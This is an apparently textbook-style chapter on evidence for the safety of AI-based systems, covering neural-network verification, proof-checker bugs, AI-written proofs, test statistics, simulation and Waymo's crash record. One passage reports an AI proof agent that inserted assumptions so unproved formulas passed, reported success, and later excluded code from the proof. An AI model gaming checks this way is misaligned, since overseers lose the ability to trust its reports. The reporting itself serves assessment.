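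Networks can be trained so that proofs about them succeed more often, but this training makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include state-of-the-art networks of this kind for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Of the test images, one network classifies 83.54% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness around a correct answer for 66.04% when r is 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network trained for r = 8/255, only about 3% of the range, the figures fall to 57.19% and 35.49%.

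### Why robustness does not show that pedestrians are detected

A pedestrian detector can be robust and still wrong, just as a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is robust because its answer never changes. Requiring a correct answer on the original picture fixes this, but only for pictures that someone has labelled.

The larger problem is that proofs about small pixel changes cover few of the differences between real scenes. If a pedestrian takes one step or wears a coat of another colour, many pixels change by far more than r. The indoor task in the table comes closer to real changes because it covers all the pixel values that occur as the camera moves. But the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot at walking pace covers in less than 10 microseconds. Like the fog proofs for the sign detector, these proofs also hold only around the pictures in the test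 set. The claim that the detector finds pedestrians therefore still has to rest on sampled tests, and the proofs add some assurance against small disturbances.

The 45 collision-avoidance networks are small, with 300 neurons each, and advise an aircraft whether and how to turn. Their five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, all have known bounds. One of the original properties is roughly that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. An aviation engineer can read this as a safety requirement. The proof covers a whole region of possible encounters, including those nobody has recorded or simulated. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check.

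The 47 refutations are useful too, since each gives a specific encounter in which the network violates the property. The developer can then retrain the network, add a rule that overrides it, or argue that the encounter is harmless. Where the proof succeeded, the safety case still has to show that the sensors report the other aircraft's position accurately and that the aircraft follows the network's advice. Even then, the ten properties fall far short of guaranteeing that there will be no collisions.

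The proof for the drone controller in the table also covers physical behaviour. It shows that the controller returns the drone to a stable state from anywhere in a certain region. However, the proof models the drone's motion with a second neural network, trained to approximate the equations of flight, so it can support a claim about a real drone only if someone bounds the error of that approximation.

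### Trust in the verification tools

Verification tools are software and have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, and an unfinished newcomer gave 955 because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. Anyone can easily catch a false "refuted" by running the supposed counterexample through the network, but a false "proved" is discovered only if somebody finds a real counterexample.

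In the competition, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT had given ten incorrect answers on other tasks. It may have been right here, but the designers of this task had removed most cases with counterexamples and warn that the task may fail to expose unsound tools. ACT received full marks. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

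Rounding is a subtler source of error. Many verifiers model arithmetic as exact, but computers round at every step, so a property proved with almost no margin may not hold on the actual hardware.

Proof checkers for ordinary software rely on a much smaller trusted core, called the kernel, but the kernel can fail too. In July 2026, Lean fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted (Lean, 2026). Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, Lean fixed another bug with the same effect, found by Ramana Kumar. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have that bug, but Kumar showed that an attacker could exploit Lean's bug together with an unrelated one in nanoda.

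In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a fault outside the kernel. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for one operation on text, and the company used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem showed that this proof relied on the compiler. All of these were deliberate attacks, and someone writing a proof in good faith is unlikely to hit such a bug. Still, a safety case can be expected to include a list of the axioms and the result of a second checker written by other people, since both take little effort.

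Safety cases have traditionally cited only a tool's result. Denney and Pai, in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, object that this doesn't let an assessor judge why the result deserves trust or whether it suits the claim. They propose that the safety case also include an argument about how the tool produced the result. Their example is again the autopilot of the Swift unmanned aircraft, and the claim is that it correctly computes the aileron setting during descent.

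An engineer first restates this claim in AutoCert's formal language. The restatement appears in the safety case as a separate step, which an assessor can question. AutoCert, the theorem provers and the program that assembles the argument then work much as in the earlier study of this autopilot. Where AutoCert cannot break a claim down, a person has to inspect that part of the code. The assessor can trace the aileron claim to the code, the assumptions, the prover and each proof.

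This does more to show whether the output suits the claim than whether it can be trusted. The generated argument repeats AutoCert's reasoning, so a fault in AutoCert would produce a faulty argument that looked complete. Denney and Pai acknowledge that they had not yet dealt with the argument about the tool itself. Basir and colleagues observe that users of such a system no longer need to trust the program but must trust the certifier.

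### When AI writes the proofs

The main objection to these methods used to be the effort they required. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to the need to write proofs by hand than to any limit of the theory. AI has largely removed that need for some kinds of software. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had AI agents write most of the xv6 proof. They finished in 102 days, including the time to build their framework, and found 11 bugs in xv6. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a similar approach for cryptographic code already in production.

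Philipp's agents proved 49,280 formulas about some 78,000 lines of code. He estimates that supervising them took 20 to 40 times less labour than verification by hand. He bases this on a single module that took about six hours to supervise, whereas a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable one. He calls the comparison illustrative, but even half that saving would make proof practical for more projects.

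Proof coverage can still be uneven. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software repositories, GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote both the code and the proofs, but it often left repositories unfinished. Agents tended to fail on specifications whose proofs needed long chains of intermediate results. Because the unproved specifications are not a random sample, a safety case should list each one instead of quoting the percentage.

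*When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) argues that once proofs are easy to produce, proof becomes a stronger approach than testing, because one proof covers every input. This holds for any property that someone has written down correctly. As proofs become easier to produce, the main risk is therefore a mistake in the properties, which AI writes less reliably than it writes proofs. *Specula* (2026), which uses AI agents to model large systems, reports that AI-written models often omit important behaviour. For well-known protocols, agents tend to state the textbook properties even where the real code deliberately departs from them.

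An agent may also get a proof to pass by weakening what has to be proved. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some formulas, it inserted statements that made the prover assume them, and reported success. Philipp caught this in review and banned it. The agent later excluded stretches of code from the proof altogether. He couldn't ban exclusions outright, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to be excluded. An assessor of AI-proved software should therefore ask for every assumption and exclusion, and for a person's reason for each.

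*TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for proofs about system designs, notes that building a proof can expose weaknesses in the stated properties. This helps to correct the properties only if a person looks at what the attempt revealed. A program checks Kaashoek and Zeldovich's 1.6 million lines of proof, so they did not have to read them, but they had to decide what the theorem should state and help design the layers of specification beneath it. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

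## Tests on sampled data and in simulation

When proof cannot settle a claim, as with a pedestrian detector, a developer can run the system on a sample of inputs, count the failures and estimate how often it will fail in use. Failure in use has a probability because chance decides which input comes next. If a detector always misses people in a certain kind of dark coat, its failure probability includes the chance that the next pedestrian is wearing one. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that existing standards nevertheless set no target failure probabilities for software, because software normally gives the same output for the same input.

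### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reach 95% confidence, the developer rules out every value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The limit is the value for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. A claim that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. At 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n, so the same claim needs 46,000 tests.

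The 95% describes the test method. If the system failed once in 10,000 demands or more often, at most 5% of such test campaigns would finish without a failure. The 95% is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what was known about the system before testing.

The developer can continue the campaign after a failure but then needs more tests in total, about 47,000 with one failure and about 63,000 with two. These figures come from the same formula that Kane and colleagues apply to road deaths in an excerpt on Koopman's blog. But the developer has to choose the total in advance. A team that plans 30,000 tests, then extends to 47,000 after one failure and to 63,000 after a second, gets three chances to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 demands would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing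 Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) repeats a call for a stronger statistical basis for such stopping rules in scenario-based testing.

### When the bound holds

The test inputs have to match the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose a delivery robot misses 1 obstacle in 2,000 in dry weather and 1 in 100 in rain. On a test set with 1% rain, it misses about 0.6 obstacles in 1,000. In a town where it rains 10% of the time, it misses about 1.5 in 1,000, so the test would support a claim of "fewer than 1 in 1,000" that is false in the town. Training data seldom match the profile because, as Dong and colleagues note, developers usually balance the data so that the model does well on every category.

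The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but they show a few streets in one kind of light. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one picture will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. Failures can also be linked across a fleet, since every vehicle runs the same software with the same faults. Kane and colleagues mention blizzards, clock changes and holiday costumes as events that affect many vehicles at once.

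Finally, the system must stay unchanged, and the developers must not have used the test set to shape it. Suppose a team wants to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 with 3,000 clean tests. A version that fails exactly once in 1,000 inputs has a 5% chance of passing them all by luck. If the team trains 20 such versions, which fail on different pictures, and keeps any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The team would then report 3,000 tests without a failure for a system that doesn't meet the claim. Adding the missed pictures to the training data and running the same test again is worse, because the model may have memorised them. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the team has run on the test set.

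### Checking the neighbourhood of each input

Even 30,000 pictures are a tiny share of what a camera can see, and a classifier that is right about all of them may still not be robust. Dong and colleagues, including the reliability researcher Xingyu Zhao, built a model that combines the operational profile with evidence about robustness. They divide the input space into m small cells and estimate the probability λ that the classifier gets the next random input wrong:

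λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier is wrong about a random input from that cell.

They demonstrate the method on a problem set by the train maker Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square. Every cell should have only one correct answer, so it has to be smaller than the gap between points with different labels. They measured this gap as 0.004013 and used cells with sides of 0.004, giving a grid of 250 by 250. To estimate the profile, they spread each recorded point into a smooth hump and added up the humps. They then drew random points in each cell and counted the classifier's wrong answers. They took each cell's correct label from the recorded points in it. If a cell had no recorded points, they used the classifier's own majority vote as the label, and if its points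 had conflicting labels, they counted every answer in that cell as wrong.

In this toy problem, weighting by the profile raised the estimate from 0.0030 to 0.0049, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common.

The ordinary test error, however, was 0.018, almost four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low average failure rate across cells as a sign that the classifier is robust. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is a direct estimate of λ, and an assessor would want the difference explained. The vote in the empty cells may be one cause, because it counts a classifier that is consistently wrong there as right. The published upper bound of 0.004899 also needs checking. It follows from the model's formula only if the figure listed as the variance, 0.000004, is a standard deviation.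 If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.0088.

With images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can check them all. Dong and colleagues used a neural network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the profile from those numbers, and checked the region around each picture in a random sample. Formal proofs can also help, because once a verifier has proved part of a cell safe, the developer can cautiously count only the rest as failures.

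For a wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of sign, training for robustness cut the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.98 to about 0.81. The model's results indicated that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. The model depends on seven stated assumptions, including that inputs are spread evenly within a cell and that estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues concede that this independence is hard to justify in practice.

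### Adding evidence from operation

A test on data from the operating domain leaves out two things that affect safety in use: the system may end up outside that domain, and a monitor may catch some of its failures. Kläs and colleagues bring both into one bound:

P ≤ T × (1 − S − D) + S × (1 − G)

P is the probability that the component causes a safety violation. T is the upper bound that testing gives for its failure rate, and S is the probability that it is used outside the operating domain. D is the share of failures that a monitor detects during operation, and G is the share of out-of-domain uses that the system detects.

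The example is a stop-sign recogniser for public streets in Germany, with made-up figures. P must be at most 0.002, at 99.99% confidence. The table shows the largest T allowed as more evidence is added to the argument, first with perfect labels in the test data and then with 1 label in 1,000 wrong.

| What the argument includes | Largest T, perfect labels | Largest T, 1 in 1,000 labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
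| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also, 0.05% of use is outside the domain | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also, a monitor detects at least 30% of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also, GPS detects that the car has left Germany | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

On 100,000 pictures of stop signs, the first row allows fewer than 149 misses if the labels are perfect and fewer than 64 if they are not. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every wrong label hides a failure. Under that assumption, a developer whose labels are wrong once in 1,000 pictures can never support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, however many tests the system passes, so improving the labels would help more than adding pictures.

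They are just as cautious about use outside the domain. They count every input there as a failure, because no sample can represent everything that lies outside. They estimate S from expert judgement and from records of where the fleet has driven and how often signs change, and they let the estimate rise over time. They recommend general-purpose detectors of unfamiliar inputs but give them no credit in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample to measure them on. They do give credit for the GPS check, because they can estimate its effect.

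The share of misses that the monitor catches also has to come from data. In the example, the monitor caught 85 of about 200 misses, or 43%, but the sample supports a claim of only 30% at the required confidence. This share is harder to estimate with a better recogniser. One that missed only 1 sign in 10,000 would produce about ten misses in the same 100,000 pictures, too few to show much about the monitor.

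### A separate estimate for each situation

An overall failure rate may be correct without showing that the system hardly works in one situation. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) use a weighted sum like that of Dong and colleagues, but over situations that an engineer can name, such as fog at dusk, instead of thousands of cells. After r successes and s failures in a situation, the estimated success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) and the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). With no data, the estimate is one half and the uncertainty is 1.

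The method was tested on an object detector using 10,000 pictures from BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65.3%. It found 65.0% on clear days, and the estimate for rainy nights was 58.1%. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22 people, which gives an estimate of 25% with an uncertainty of 0.083. Missing all 22 would have lowered the overall figure by only 0.02 percentage points, so that figure could not have revealed the problem. Combining the estimates for each situation gives the same average of 65.3%, but with about 21 times the uncertainty, because it includes the uncertainty about the rare situations and about how often they occur.

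The result for fog is a good reason to collect more data or keep the system out of fog, but it is weaker evidence than 22 independent tests would be, because several of the people may appear in the same picture. The method also gives a distant, half-hidden person the same weight as one directly in front of the car.

CUBICS can update its estimates in operation, for instance while the detector runs in "shadow mode", without control over the vehicle. If the system estimates an 80% probability of rain when a failure occurs, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Failures can be counted only if someone establishes what was really on the road. Old results keep their full weight, so the estimates can lag when the detector's performance changes. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, most of which would contain no data. The estimates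 also leave out any situation that nobody has defined.

### Whether the simulator is faithful

Collecting enough real pictures of fog at dawn to fill the gap could take years, but a simulator can produce thousands of foggy mornings in a day. If the developers use a simulator, the safety case also has to support the claims that it resembles reality in the ways that matter and that they chose the right scenarios.

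*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Testing in a simulator that is easier than reality gives engineers false confidence, and testing in a harder one leads them to investigate faults that the real system doesn't have.

A test is often partly simulated. In some set-ups, a real car brakes for a virtual pedestrian, which tests the brakes but not the camera's view of a real person. In others, the planning software receives the exact position of every object, so the test does not show how the software would handle the errors of a real perception system. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, permits such idealised perception in its virtual tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that tests run this way do not establish how robust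 the car's perception is. Similarly, Dong and colleagues assessed their underwater robot on images from a simulator, so their reliability estimate applies only to simulated water until someone compares the simulated water with real water.

Showing that simulated pictures look realistic is not enough either. Two pictures that look alike to a person may produce different detections, and a late detection may or may not turn a safe stop into a crash. Only 61 of the 235 studies report more than one of four types of measurement: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. The most direct check is to run the same scenario in the simulator and on a track and compare the verdicts.

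*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compares simulation with track tests for a car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. In eight track runs of two scenarios that had failed in simulation, the car broke the safety requirement five times and hit the test pedestrian once. In that run the car braked at first, then kept inching forward while the pedestrian hesitated. Of the runs that were safe or marginally safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

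The simulator was therefore good at finding scenarios worth testing, though three of the eight runs were false alarms. The 93.3% is less reassuring than it looks because the sample was small. If it means 14 of 15 runs, as the percentage suggests, the true share of unsafe runs could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. Track results also varied from run to run, so a single track run can neither confirm nor refute a simulator. In one scenario that was safe in simulation, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian on the track, and in another the closest distance ranged from 3 to 14 metres.

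In its guidelines, the UN Economic Commission for Europe recommends such comparisons and asks developers to justify any conclusion about conditions outside those they compared. When developers retrain the driving system or replace a sensor model, they have to work out which earlier comparisons still apply. Even a simulator that reproduces a recorded drive perfectly may still be inaccurate once the car leaves the recorded path.

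### Whether the scenarios are the right ones

Once a rare event is known, developers can test a vehicle's response to it in simulation instead of on the road. But according to *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, discovering such events still takes as many road miles as before.

Data from ordinary cars can help, but they lack the situations that people know how to avoid. Kane and colleagues call this the "human filter". They imagine an emergency braking system that works badly when there is an obstacle in a tight bend. If people habitually slow down for such bends, the accident records will not show the fault, but an autonomous car that takes the bend faster will encounter it.

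Simulation is most useful for what Koopman and his co-authors call corner cases, which are unusual combinations of ordinary conditions, such as ice, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian on the road. A program can generate these systematically from a list of conditions. Simulation is much less useful for edge cases, which are rare situations that need special design work and may not be on anyone's list. An edge case can look unremarkable to a person, such as a light haze that makes the perception software fail.

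When developers fix every fault that a simulation finds and rerun it until it passes, the remaining faults are the ones that its scenarios cannot find. The software tester Boris Beizer called this the "pesticide paradox", after the insects that survive a pesticide. A clean final run shows that the system is free of faults in those scenarios, but a slightly different scenario may still trigger one. Developers therefore need to test a fix on new scenarios as well as the old ones.

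How much the fixes improve safety depends on how many faults there are. Suppose a system has 1,000 faults, and each causes a crash once in 100 million miles. Together they cause a crash every 100,000 miles. If the developers find and fix 100 of them, which may take years of work, the crash rate falls by only 10%.

A score from simulated tests also does not measure risk without data on how often the scenarios occur in real traffic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software, for adding up failures in ordinary and critical test cases without relating the mix of cases to real traffic. Such a score can support a claim that a test campaign is good at finding faults, but not a claim about crashes per million miles.

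### Oversampling rare events

A simulator that follows the operational profile faithfully will produce dangerous events as rarely as the real world does. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, consider plain mileage impractical even in simulation for this reason. They use importance sampling, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes as drawing samples from a distribution in which the rare event is overrepresented. To correct for this, each simulated crash gets the weight

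weight = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability of that course of events in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the simulator.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs once in 100,000 miles of real traffic, and the car crashes in one cut-in out of ten. The car therefore crashes once in a million miles, and a simulation with cut-ins at their real frequency would need about 10 million miles to produce ten crashes. If the simulator makes cut-ins 1,000 times as common, ten crashes occur in 10,000 miles. Each is counted as one thousandth of a crash, so the estimate is 0.01 crashes in 10,000 miles, which equals the real rate of one crash in a million miles.

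In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied their assessment to Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. In one part of the assessment, a set of predefined scenarios similar to a driving test, the system showed 6 of 14 required skills. Its crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times that of an average human driver, and the tests revealed previously unknown dangerous scenarios.

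This is strong evidence that the system was not ready for public roads. It is a less demanding trial of the sampling method, because a system that crashes every 330 miles would soon crash in a plain simulation too. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a more demanding trial, in which two methods for finding rare failures found some in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain random simulation found none.

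Importance sampling can go wrong if the developers misjudge which situations are dangerous. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If a simulation consists almost entirely of cut-ins, and some ordinary situation appears a tenth as often as it does in real driving, each crash in that situation has to count ten times, and the estimate may depend on whether one such crash happens to occur. If the situation never appears in the simulation, the estimate leaves out those crashes.

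Calculating the weights also requires knowing p(x). If dangerous cut-ins occur twice as often as the developers assumed, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate, and further simulation will not reveal the error. The developers have to observe traffic to find out how often cut-ins occur.

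## Field data and clinical trials

A record of real use is the most direct evidence for a claim about injuries or deaths, because events such as dangerous cut-ins happen at their true frequency and nobody has to estimate it. But serious events are rare, and the system often changes before the record is long enough to settle the claim.

### How far a car must drive

In *The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), Koopman and his co-authors start from the US death rate in 2016, which was 1.18 per 100 million miles, or one per 85 million. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that a car does at least as well is

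required miles = χ²(0.95, 2r + 2) × 85 million ÷ 2

Here r is the number of deaths during the test, and χ²(0.95, k) is the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, a standard value in statistical tables.

| Deaths during the test | χ² value | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.99 | 255 million |
| 1 | 9.49 | 403 million |
| 2 | 12.59 | 535 million |

The first row applies the 3/n bound again, with miles in place of tests. A car that is only a little safer than human drivers will usually fail this test, which requires 255 million miles without a death. A car that kills half as often as human drivers has a 22% chance of passing, and one that kills a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

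### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes more about its driverless mileage than other US operators. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in this table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

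| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain the difference in injuries. A count of 182 crashes is compatible with a true rate of about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 3.77, so any serious doubt has to be about the benchmark.

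Police records miss many crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the benchmark to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, a method that *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) uses. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

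Comparisons of crash rates depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate is comparable only with the 3.3 figure. Measured against 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look almost 1.8 times as dangerous.

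The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is appropriate for the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than the drivers now on the road, but not for the claim that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo would like to make the second comparison too, but it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### The insurance institute's count

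Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked Waymo's safety by another method for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They removed minor incidents from the driverless cars' record instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. To do this, they read the description of each incident that companies had reported to the regulator and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had no expensive sensors or company name.

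Between July 2021 and December 2024, 736 crashes were found on public roads with the automation engaged, and 159 of them were judged to be, or possibly be, worth reporting. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

The crash rate depends heavily on which crashes are judged reportable. The 736 crashes include 372 with driverless Waymo cars. If all 372 counted, the rate would be about 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate. If only the 25 that clearly deserved a report counted, it would be 0.5. The higher figure is unrealistic because it includes scrapes that few people would report. Teoh and his co-authors counted every "maybe" as reportable, which biases the comparison against Waymo. Their analysis is independent, but it relies on crash descriptions that the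 companies wrote and mileage that Waymo supplied.

The two benchmarks also differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate on either comparison, by 90% against Waymo's benchmark and 76% against Teoh and colleagues'. An assessor can be confident that the rate is lower but should not put much weight on the exact percentage.

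In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate, so the study gave no useful evidence about Austin. By June 2026 the cars had driven 21 million miles there, and Waymo reported an injury crash rate 84% below its benchmark.

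Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% injured nobody, compared with 55% of those with people inside. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people to injure. This benefits the public, at least if robotaxis don't add traffic, but it doesn't make passengers any safer. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

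### Why deaths are harder

Waymo's 271 million miles exceed the 255 million in the calculation, but they don't settle the claim about deaths. The company doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage still too small to detect a significant difference. The figure of 85 million miles per death is also a national average for all roads, whereas Waymo's comparison excludes freeways.

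In the IIHS data, which allow a closer comparison, human drivers on ordinary roads in the cities studied were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or once per 45 million miles. This rate is higher than the national figure partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. Waymo had no fatal crash in the study's 50 million miles, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

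Human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo could claim with 95% confidence to do better if its cars had been in no more than one, but the claim would narrowly fail with two. Its cars have been in three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, and its record is right around the limit of what the mileage can show. This calculation is rough because Waymo's mix of cities differs from the study's.

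A developer that uses injury crashes as a proxy for deaths, and concludes that deaths are also down by 82%, needs to argue that the mix of mild and severe crashes is the same for driverless cars as for people. The mix may be better, since the cars don't drink or speed, but it may also include new kinds of crash. In 2023 another car's impact threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her and probably injured her further. Waymo offers simulation as a partial substitute for data on deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and its software avoided all of them when it took the role of the car that started the crash, and 82% when it took the role of the other car. People had caused these crashes, so the result cannot reveal new kinds of crash that driverless cars might cause.

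### "Proven in use" and changing software

A "proven in use" argument, which relies on a record of past use, holds only if the system hasn't changed. Waymo's figures combine all software releases, because separate figures would each cover fewer miles. The 82% is an average over many versions, weighted toward recent ones because the fleet has grown.

Whether a new release can build its own safety record depends on the claim. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's total mileage rose from about 100 million to 271 million, or roughly 3.3 million miles a week. At that pace, one unchanged release would need about a year and a half to cover the 255 million miles needed for a claim about deaths. For injuries, a single week might be enough. Human drivers would have about 12 injury crashes in 3.3 million miles, so a release with six or fewer has done better at 95% confidence, and at Waymo's average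 rate it would have about two. A careful developer would wait longer than a week to test the release in more varied weather, but could still build a record on injuries fairly quickly. For deaths, the safety case has to rely on older releases, and someone must show by analysis that the changes since then did no harm.

Koopman and his co-authors also warn against no longer counting a failure once engineers have fixed it. If developers remove every fixed failure from the record, no number of failures can count against the system. To justify leaving one out, the developer has to show that the engineers found the real cause and that few similar faults remain. Showing that they found the real cause is especially hard if the fix was to retrain a network.

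The mileage formula also assumes that failures occur independently, but cars with the same software share its faults. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet because on faster roads a car might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Heavy rain floods many roads in a city at once, so millions of dry miles provide little evidence about the next storm, and one storm could cause several crashes before anybody changed the software. NHTSA reports that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim remedy. In safety-case terms, Waymo narrowed the operating domain until it had a better fix.

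### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars sometimes did not stay stopped. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking a priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing.

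Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The crash record could not have revealed the bus fault, which added no injury crashes to the roughly 12 expected between mid-September and mid-November. That estimate applies the fleet's average crash rate to the some 18 million miles it drove in that period, at about two million miles a week.

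NHTSA opened its investigation in October because of a single media report from Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency argues that other such incidents had probably happened already, because Waymo had over 100 million miles on record.

A claim about school buses needs its own count of how often the cars met a stopped bus and how often they remained stopped. To support "fewer than 1 violation in 1,000 encounters", cars running one version of the software would have to meet about 3,000 stopped buses without a violation. Waymo's public crash data do not include the number of encounters. Before deciding on the recall, the company's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, so a comparison with human drivers may be possible.

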